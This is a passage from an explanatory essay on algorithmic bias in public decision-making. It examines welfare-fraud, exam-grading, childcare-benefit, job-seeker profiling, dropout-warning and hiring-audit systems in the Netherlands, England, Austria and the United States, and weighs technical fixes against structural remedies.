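Braun and colleagues tested the inputs by copying the training data, changing one fact about everyone in each copy and running the city's model on it. When everyone was recorded as having poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone was recorded as having good Dutch. When everyone was recorded as a woman, it flagged 1.25 times as many people as when everyone was recorded as a man. When the journalists changed several facts at once, it flagged migrant mothers more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

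These tests are strong evidence of how the model worked, although some altered records describe unlikely people. They don't show whether the higher scores were wrong. The city withheld the outcomes of its investigations, so the journalists could not check whether people with poor Dutch had broken the rules more often. But the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination based on origin.

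The model also gave higher scores to people with money problems, who were more than twice as likely as others to be flagged. Discrimination law offers them less protection because most discrimination statutes do not cover poverty, as Philipp Hacker and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Hacker & Borgesius on Automated Poverty*, 2026).

The model's low accuracy may make the burden harder to defend. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent better than random selection. If random checks find a broken rule 21 percent of the time, that suggests the model's success rate was about 32 percent, so roughly two thirds of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong.

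Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. External auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results, according to an investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports listed by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city says its own tests also found bias, and that changing the inputs four times did not remove it. The model's code included a check for over-represented groups, but staff never used it.

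van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, date the final end of the system to 2023, after the journalists had published their findings. Rotterdam said it was designing a more transparent replacement, and Amsterdam tried to build a fair model of its own. Elsewhere, older methods survived. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that several municipalities kept using software with the same calculations as a fraud scorecard that the Netherlands had phased out in 2020.

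### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Universities still needed grades for A-levels, the exams that most applicants take at 18. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the national distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual interpreted this largely as keeping each school's grades consistent with its past results.

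Teachers submitted a grade for every pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils from best to worst. Ofqual combined the ranking with the school's recent results in that subject and with pupils' results in the exams they had taken at 16. Its technical report, published on results day, gives a formula for the share of a class that should receive each grade. If everyone's earlier results are known, it reduces to

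share = c + q − p.

Here c is the share of the school's previous pupils who got the grade. The other two terms adjust for differences between year groups. The term q is the share of this year's pupils predicted to get the grade from their results at 16 using national data, and p is the same prediction for the previous pupils.

In a hypothetical class of 20 at a school where 10 percent of previous pupils got an A, with q at 20 percent and p at 15 percent, the formula gives 10 + 20 − 15 = 15 percent, or three As. If the teachers had awarded six As, the pupils ranked fourth, fifth and sixth would drop to a B, however good their work was. Ofqual made further adjustments to keep national results steady, but in a class of this size the teachers' grades themselves had no influence.

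A school's past results are a poor guide to a very small class, so Ofqual made an exception.

| Entries in the subject, averaged over 2020 and earlier years | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|
| Up to about 5 | The teachers' grade |
| About 5 to 15 | A mixture of the teachers' grade and the calculated one |
| More than 15 | The ranking and the calculated distribution |

The exception had a sound statistical reason, but it favoured pupils at private schools, which have more small classes. Under teachers' generous grading, about 38 percent of entries would have received an A or A*, the two highest grades, compared with about 25 percent in 2019. Pupils in small classes kept this advantage. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 points at sixth-form colleges, many of which have large classes.

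When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1 percent of A-level grades in England, almost 280,000, were lower than teachers had proposed. The model had lowered 35.6 percent by one grade, 3.3 percent by two and 0.2 percent by three, and had raised about 2 percent. Some pupils whose grades fell lost university places.

Many of those reductions would have happened under any method that kept national results steady, so the 39.1 percent is not an error rate. The objection is to how the model distributed them. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results had no exam in which to prove the prediction wrong. The share of pupils with a C or better also fell further from the teachers' grades in the most deprived third (10.4 points) than in the least deprived third (8.3 points). Ofqual found no evidence that the model had introduced bias, because gaps between groups were similar to those in earlier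 years. This was a reasonable check for whether the model had widened old gaps, but a model built to reproduce past results was likely to pass it.

After protests, the government and Ofqual dropped the calculated grades on 17 August. Pupils received their teachers' grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. England has not used the model since. Teachers set the grades in 2021, and exams returned in 2022.

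### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and can reclaim it if a parent turns out not to qualify. From 2013, it used a risk model to choose some of the applications for officials to check. According to *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026), the government presented automated scoring as a replacement for officials' discretion. The model's inputs included income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

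An application with a high score went to an official. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official received no explanation of the score. The official asked the parent for proof of childcare costs and could stop the payments. The recovery rules then determined what happened next, and they applied regardless of how the authority had selected the parent.

| What happened to parents | What caused it |
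|---|---|
| Some individual applications went to an official for checking | The risk model |
| Whole groups of parents came under suspicion together | Anti-fraud officials who suspected the childcare agency that the parents used |
| Payments stopped before an investigation had finished | Officials' decisions |
| Parents had to repay the whole benefit because of a small gap in their proof | The law, as the tax authority and the highest administrative court interpreted it until October 2019 |
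| Parents with large debts could not get an affordable repayment plan | Officials who recorded intent or gross negligence |

The repayment rule was harsh. In a hypothetical case, a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000. The parents should pay the remaining €2,000 but can document only €1,500. Under the strict interpretation, they must repay the full €10,000. Under a proportional rule, they would repay about €420, because they can prove 96 percent of the costs.

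The rule also multiplied any bias in the selection. Suppose that, among parents with a €500 gap like this one, the authority checks 10 percent of non-Dutch parents and 5 percent of Dutch parents. The strict rule would cost non-Dutch families an average of €1,000 and Dutch families €500. The proportional rule would cost them about €42 and €21. The model is equally biased under both rules, but the difference between the groups' average losses falls from €500 to €21.

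Parents had little chance to contest the decisions. The tax authority often sent letters without saying which document was missing, and the highest administrative court usually sided with the authority until 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised how 232 families were treated in one investigation. Officials had stopped their benefits because they suspected the families' childminding agency, so even an unbiased risk model would not have protected them.

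Braun and colleagues say the extent of the statistical model's role in the affair remains unclear. This fits the evidence better than O'Sullivan's description of the affair as a model carrying out a narrow order to recover money for the state, which gives the model too much of the blame. The model's use of nationality was still a serious fault, and the Dutch data protection authority found it unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

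O'Sullivan reports that the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. Most had migrant backgrounds, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Many fell deep into debt. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned a month later. The tax authority has abandoned the model. By 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, and it planned to continue compensation until at least 2027.

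### Austria's forecast for job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), wanted to spend its training budget where it would do the most good. In 2018 it announced a model that would divide job seekers into three groups (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*).

| Group | Definition | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
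| High chances | More than a 66% chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months | Less, because these people would probably find work anyway |
| Middle chances | Everyone else | The most |
| Low chances | Less than a 25% chance of at least six months' work in the next two years | Fewer expensive programmes, and advice from outside organisations |

*Information That Matters* (2024) lists the model's inputs as age, sex, citizenship, education, health, care duties, occupation, work history, the local labour market and the length of unemployment. It notes that the model counted care duties only for women.

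The published example of the model deducted 0.14 for being a woman and another 0.15 for care duties. These weights are not percentages, because the model adds them to the logarithm of the odds of finding work. In its reference group of young Austrian men with only compulsory schooling, 54 percent reached the short-term goal. The odds are 0.54/0.46 = 1.17, so the weights give

Woman: 1.17 × e^(−0.14) = 1.02, or a 51% chance

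Woman with care duties: 1.17 × e^(−0.29) = 0.88, or a 47% chance.

A man with care duties would stay at 54 percent.

AMS said the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. It defended the weights in more detail in a letter to Austria's Ombud for Equal Treatment, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019). The developers had used the careers of 1.2 million people and found that care duties reduced women's chances of finding work but not men's. Some versions of the model also raised women's scores, because long-term unemployed women were more likely to find work than men in the reference group.

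This defence is plausible as a description, but it doesn't settle how AMS should use the forecast. The description also soon became inaccurate. *Bias does not equal bias* points out that the model was trained on labour market data from before the pandemic, which drastically changed work in tourism, retail and construction.

A lower score could bring more help, because the middle group was due to get the most support. A man with a 68 percent chance would be in the high group, while the same deduction would put a comparable woman at 65 percent, in the middle group. AMS reported that women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the other two. Older people and refugees were over-represented in the low group. The model was therefore most likely to restrict support for people with several disadvantages at once, such as a woman over 50 with health problems and a non-EU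 passport.

AMS's definition of a good forecast was also open to criticism. It set the cut-offs so that at least 80 percent of predictions for the high group and 85 percent for the low group would be right. When the Ombud asked about false positives and false negatives, AMS replied that the distinction made no sense, since each cut-off could produce only one kind of error and the middle group carried no prediction. But an overall figure can hide differences between demographic groups. If two thirds of the low group were men, an error rate of 15 percent could mean 10 percent for men and 25 percent for women.

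The cut-offs also reflected a judgement about whom support helps. AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for people with high or low chances of finding work. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) compares such a rule with one that helps the people at highest risk first. In its invented population, where women are three times as likely as others to have care duties, the Austrian-style rule widens the gender gap to 17 percentage points. This result depends on assumptions about how much training helps each group, so it shows what could happen and does not estimate the effect in Austria.

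AMS intended its advisers to discuss the score with each job seeker and correct it if needed. In a pilot, advisers agreed with the model in three cases out of four. When they disagreed, they tended to be slightly more pessimistic, so AMS planned an extra check before an adviser could move someone into the low group. It also said the outside organisations would offer the low group at least twice as much individual support as its own offices. *Bias does not equal bias* cites an evaluation that warned of a "one-way street", in which people sent to these organisations might not regain access to the full range of programmes. If they then found less work, their results could lower the forecasts for similar people later.

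None of this harm is documented, because the system never came into full use. AMS told the Ombud in April 2019 that it had only categorised people and had not yet treated anyone differently because of the score. Mandatory use was due to start in January 2021, but the data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. The authority found no sufficient legal basis for the profiling and feared that busy advisers would simply adopt the scores.

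A five-year legal dispute followed. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, reasoning that advisers made the final decision. In 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court annulled that judgment (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*). It relied on a new European ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, under which calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a later decision depends heavily on it, even when a person signs off on that later decision. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had not established how much the AMS score would influence the grouping.

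On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again decided for AMS. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports the court's finding that advisers always interviewed the job seeker first and had real authority to correct the score. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. The court relied heavily on AMS's training, guidelines and monitoring, which are evidence of what advisers were supposed to do. Only nationwide use could have shown whether they would do it under time pressure.

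The victory came too late to save the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had to delete the data in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. The head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not revive the project. The litigation concerned data protection, so the courts never decided whether deducting points for being a woman was unlawful discrimination.

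## Whether technical fixes are enough

Rotterdam, Ofqual, the Dutch tax authority and AMS all gave up their disputed models. An institution can instead try a technical fix, which can change the data, the model or the threshold. This is usually less disruptive because the institution's rules, budget and staff stay the same. Whether a fix is enough depends partly on its purpose, since it can remove a model's error and still leave a gap between groups that the error did not cause.

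### Five kinds of fix

| Fix | What developers change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Better label | The outcome the model predicts | Somebody must have recorded a better outcome |
| Reweighted data | How much each past case counts in training | Weights that suit past applicants may not suit new ones |
| Constraint in training | The goal the software pursues when it fits the model | Somebody must choose the fairness condition and its price |
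| Group thresholds | The cut-off for each group | The lender or court must use group membership openly |
| Search among models | Which of several equally accurate models to use | All of them may have a similar gap |

Of the technical fixes, choosing a better label for the algorithm to predict has the best-documented success. When a health algorithm predicted illness instead of spending, the share of Black patients among those it selected nearly doubled.

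Reweighting changes how much each case counts in training but not its label. Suppose investigators found fault with 40 of 100 past applications from citizens and 60 of 100 from foreigners. A developer who suspects that the investigators were harsher on foreigners can count each faulted citizen as 50/40 = 1.25 cases and each faulted foreigner as 50/60 = 0.83. Cleared citizens then count as 0.83 and cleared foreigners as 1.25, so both groups have a fault rate of 50 percent in the training data. But if foreigners really did make more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were only in Dutch, the weighting distorts an accurate record.

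A constraint in training makes unfairness count as a kind of error. The software looks for the model with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × gap between groups,

where λ is the price of a one-point gap. Suppose one model has an error rate of 20 percent and a gap of 12 points, and another has 21 percent and 4 points. The software chooses the second model only if λ is above 0.125. No calculation can tell the developer what λ should be.

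Setting a separate risk threshold for each group can equalise error rates without retraining the model. But Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, points out in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that an explicitly higher threshold for Black defendants would often break American law against disparate treatment.

Searching among models avoids that problem. Two hiring models may each misjudge 200 of 1,000 applicants but make their mistakes on different people. As a result, the first selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, while the second selects 36 percent of women and 40 percent of men. Using the second raises the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.9 with no loss of accuracy. In American employment law, a claimant can challenge even a job-related test by showing that an equally effective one with less adverse impact was available. However, a developer who compares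 hundreds of models on the same data will find some that look fair by luck, and should test the chosen model on new applicants.

### Amsterdam's corrected welfare model

Amsterdam tested a technical fix on real welfare applicants. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace caseworkers in choosing which new applications to investigate. By the city's figures, more than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

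The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. Its developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so any bias in the investigators' judgments could carry over into the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

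The city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It therefore compared the number of people wrongly flagged in each group with the size of the whole group. Other conditions gave different pictures of the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
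| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts. The figures imply that 47 percent of Dutch and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, so no realistic model could have met every fairness condition. Meeting the city's own condition would also have left a gap. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, it would still have flagged 28 percent of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating and 37 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not.

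Before using the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few institutions do. The model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, so the developers reweighted the training data by nationality, much as in the example of citizens and foreigners. From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened all incoming applications, and flagged applicants faced a real investigation.

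| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western applicants at nearly twice the Western rate | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model before the pilot | Neither | Men, about as before |
| Corrected model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Even before the pilot, the correction widened the difference between groups in how often a flag was wrong. It also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which was already higher for parents. In the pilot, the model led to more investigations, and these found errors about as often as the caseworkers' had. The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

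Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, and chance may have played a part because the pilot covered only three months of applications. The pilot is good evidence that a correction can work on old cases and fail on new ones, but weak evidence that no correction could have worked. Caseworkers did not screen the same applications during the pilot, so nobody knows whether they would have been fairer than the model. The city had predicted in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model would treat groups more equally and judge applications better than its staff did.

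The Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city, objected to the policy of scoring applicants. Reweighting does not change that policy, so a successful pilot would not have satisfied the council. Its comments led the city to drop age and several other inputs, but in March 2022 it still asked the city to end the experiment, because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and it considered the use of an algorithm disproportionate.

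### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin schools

From 2012, Wisconsin gave schools a yearly score for each pupil in the middle grades that predicted fairly well whether the pupil would finish high school on time. The model used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test results, absences, race and family income. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils to see whether they graduated.

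| Risk label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 83% | 97% |
| Moderate | 6% | 83% |
| High | 11% | Under 70% |

A high-risk label is supposed to prompt tutoring or counselling that keeps the pupil from dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels had this effect, using a regression discontinuity. Pupils just inside the high-risk category were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate than those just outside it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. For a moderate label instead of a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points, and the interval also included zero. The labels may therefore have helped substantially or not at all. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) described the finding as no effect, which is stronger than the data allow.

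Schools may have done too little with the scores. Staff told The Markup they had received little training on how the system made its predictions, and pupils found the high-risk label stigmatising. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no set guidance on how to act on a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. An earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no change in suspensions or low grades.

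The model also underestimated all pupils' chances of graduating, but more so for white pupils, a disparity that developers could have fixed. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80 percent, white pupils scored about 35 and others about 60. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have put white pupils ahead of equally vulnerable classmates. Recalibration would correct the order in which pupils get help but would not increase the amount of help available.

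Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. Of the 11 percent of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61 percent graduated in the full model's group and 68 percent in the simpler model's. If help raises each of these pupils' chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates.

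This argument assumes that help works equally well for pupils on either list. The simpler model also misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10 percent of pupils were not on its high-risk list even though the full model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. But the simpler model directs attention to remedies that no individual score can trigger, such as smaller classes. Juan Perdomo told The Markup that this approach was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

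Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils per grade. By a rough calculation, raising the graduation rate of the 11 percent labeled high-risk by 5 percentage points would add about 360 graduates a year. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all dropouts, and raising their graduation rate from about 70 percent to the state average of 90 percent would add about 430. More than two thirds of the pupils in those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90 percent qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. These schools are easy to identify, but nobody has shown how to raise their graduation rates that far.

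The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 while it looked for tools that better met schools' needs. In August 2026, the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page still listed them as unavailable.

### Compulsory audits in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit must measure disparities by sex and race and report them as impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

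For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for these documents. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

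This does not prove that most employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and publish nothing. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, and *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, takes its title from this problem.

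The published audits are hard to interpret too. Just over half, 53 percent, included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and this can change the result. Suppose 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black pass, the pass rate for white applicants is 50 percent, and another 50 applicants have not stated their race. The reported ratio is 0.9. If all 50 were Black, the pass rate for Black applicants would lie between

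45/150 = 30% and (45 + 50)/150 = 63%,

and the ratio between 0.6 and 1.27. With this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.8. When they assumed that missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

Some audits provided no information about actual hiring. The law allows invented test data where real data are too scarce, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers can also combine their data with data from other users of the same tool, so readers often cannot tell how much of an audit describes the employer that published it.

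Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same documents. Three quarters of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

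Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. Some employers had already stopped using AI hiring tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether this helped their applicants depends on how fairly recruiters chose without the tools.

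Because disclosure has been weak and poorly enforced in the law's first years, those years are not a fair test of what audits could do with complete data, a minimum standard and an active regulator.

### The argument for insufficiency

Critics' case against relying on technical fixes can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A technical fix acts at a single decision point.
2. It relies on records from an unequal society.
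3. People or changing conditions can undo it once the system is in use.
4. It leaves scarcity and policy as they were.
5. Therefore, even a fix that meets its target can leave structural inequality in place.

The claim about a single decision point draws heavily on *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and colleagues. Computer scientists manage complexity by abstraction, which means treating part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The paper describes several traps this creates when the goal is fairness. In the framing trap, developers draw the box so tightly that it leaves out things fairness depends on. In the welfare office, the box takes in household data and produces a list, but it leaves out the irregular jobs and the six-week stop in payments.

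Most fixes act on one decision, which matters more in some cases than in others. The hospital's problem lay largely in the label, so changing the label helped a great deal. In Wisconsin, even a perfectly accurate score would have helped only if the school had tutors to offer.

Unequal records are a serious problem for reweighting, fairness constraints and group thresholds, because developers usually use the recorded outcome to measure the gap they are trying to close. A better label can avoid this problem where the records are wrong, but not where they accurately describe unequal lives.

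Amsterdam's pilot supports the claim that putting a system into use can undo a technical fix. Officials can also undo one by ignoring the system's predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a warning by Bo Cowgill and Megan Stevenson that decision-makers may do this if designers have adjusted the predictions to serve social aims the decision-makers don't share. But the people using a model can also improve on it. In Allegheny County, workers' decisions about whom to investigate had a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced. The possibility that use will undo a fix is therefore a reason to keep measuring after launch, but it doesn't show that every correction will fail.

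The argument is most convincing on scarcity and policy. No change to Smart Check could have answered the Participation Council's objections, and better ranking can widen relative gaps when places are few. Narayanan asks what we should think of COMPAS if it had shown no racial disparity. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, and no fairness metric addresses that objection.

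The premises support the conclusion as stated, but not the stronger claim that technical fixes are useless. A patient who gets a nurse because of a better label is better off even if the health system remains unequal.

### Green's alternative

Green explains the limits of technical fixes by distinguishing formal equality, which means treating like cases alike at the moment of decision, from substantive equality, which aims to remove the social hierarchies that make the cases differ. Green argues that research on algorithmic fairness has mostly adopted the formal view. To test this view, Green imagines a perfectly accurate risk score for bail. Like the perfect predictions that Kasy and Abebe simulated, the score would have predictive parity and still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because past and present discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that raise the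 risk of crime.

Green proposes two kinds of reform. A "relational" response reduces the differences between groups before the decision is made, and a "structural" response makes an unfavourable decision less harmful. For college admissions, the relational response would give Black and white children equally good schools, and the structural one would create more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

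Green presents these reforms as an escape from the impossibility of fairness. This is partly right, because equal base rates would remove the conflict between fairness definitions and lower stakes would make it matter less. But reforms such as better schools would come too late for a judge with a hearing tomorrow. The reforms change which problems are worth working on and leave open how to set the threshold for decisions made now.

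A more practical version appears in Green's 2026 book *Algorithmic Realism*, a manual for data scientists reviewed in Guillaud's *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (2026). Boston's emergency services wanted ambulances to arrive faster. The data showed that most trips were for people who needed social services more than urgent medical care, and that these calls clustered in a few neighbourhoods in the late afternoon and early evening. Green and the emergency services proposed a dedicated team for those calls, which freed ambulances for medical emergencies. The example is Green's own and covers only one city, but it shows that data analysis can support a structural remedy, not just decisions about where to station ambulances. Green also recalls a failure in Memphis, where the city abandoned tools for finding homes to renovate after the team that built them left.

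### The case for repairing models

When a flawed model is rejected, the decision usually falls to people, who also make mistakes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions with a model's predictions, using bail records from New York City. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut pretrial crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to two fifths without increasing crime. Either gain was possible while also reducing racial disparities.

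These numbers are large, but they come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A trial in Dane County, where commissioners could ignore the score, found no significant change in new crimes or days in jail. The simulation therefore shows how much improvement may be possible, but actual courts have achieved little of it so far.

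Defenders also argue that a model is easier to inspect and correct than a person. Amsterdam's experience partly supports them. The city could measure the model's bias, change the weights and run it again on the same applications, which it could not do with its caseworkers. Narayanan, though critical of the field, agrees that bias is easier to measure in a central automated system than in many scattered human decisions. But this advantage depends on access to the system, which vendors often refuse.

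Kleinberg and other colleagues (2019), whom Green quotes, argue that algorithms can "be a positive force for social justice" because they make institutions state their trade-offs. Amsterdam had to state in writing which wrongful investigations it wanted to equalise. Its officials then overrode the advisers who represented benefit recipients, so making the trade-off explicit did not guarantee the people affected a say in it.

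Some fixes have followed public pressure. In Narayanan's examples, Facebook introduced a system to even out who sees certain advertisements, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police changed a tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He considers such cases rare, and calls fairness work on systems that distract from deeper problems "a bandage for a bandage". But he concedes that it is hard to test the common fear that small improvements delay larger reforms.

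### Remedies outside the model

Institutions can also change the setting in which a model is used. Evidence for these remedies is mostly indirect, because few of the cases include a test of one.

| Remedy | Best evidence here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More resources | Wisconsin's dropouts are concentrated in a few schools | Nobody has tested which spending would raise graduation |
| Lower stakes | Lenders' postponed payments during the pandemic reduced inequality | Leniency costs money and may weaken deterrence |
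| Rights to contest | Dutch parents could not find out which document was missing | People with time, money and lawyers use such rights more |
| Not deploying | Amsterdam avoided a model that did no better than its staff | The staff's own biases remain |

Lowering the stakes can remove most of the harm without changing any fairness metric. Suppose the repaired welfare office keeps its model and its list of 2,000 households, but continues paying them while it investigates. Immigrant families are still six times as likely to face a check, but the 1,760 listed households that owe nothing no longer go six weeks without money. The office risks overpaying the other 240 for six more weeks.

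A right to contest decisions works only if people can use it. Narayanan considers the lack of explanations and appeals a root cause of harm in welfare-fraud systems, and thinks reformers have made less progress on providing them than on bias audits. In the earlier example, settled households got 66 percent of the office's mistakes corrected and immigrant households 24 percent. If an adviser raised immigrant households' chance of getting through each of the four steps from 70 to 85 percent, they would get 52 percent of mistakes corrected (0.85⁴). Without such help, an appeals process could leave the gap unchanged.

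Not deploying a model is sensible when the alternative is at least as good or the model's purpose is objectionable. Amsterdam went back to a caseworker-run process that wrongly flagged women more often than men. Wisconsin told schools to rely on local data, so teachers' judgments presumably count for more again. No published study has compared what happened next in either place with what the model would have done.

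### What the law requires

Discrimination law mostly applies to algorithmic decisions as it does to human ones. American law restricts both disparate treatment and, in fields such as employment, unjustified disparate impact. These restrictions can conflict for institutions, because an openly race-based threshold may reduce a disparity and still be unlawful. New rules mainly add duties to test, document and disclose. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) described increasingly complex requirements for employers in that state.

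The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. It will require institutions to register these systems, among other duties. The *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, Europeans who want to challenge a score have to rely mostly on data protection and discrimination law, as the Austrian data protection authority did against AMS.
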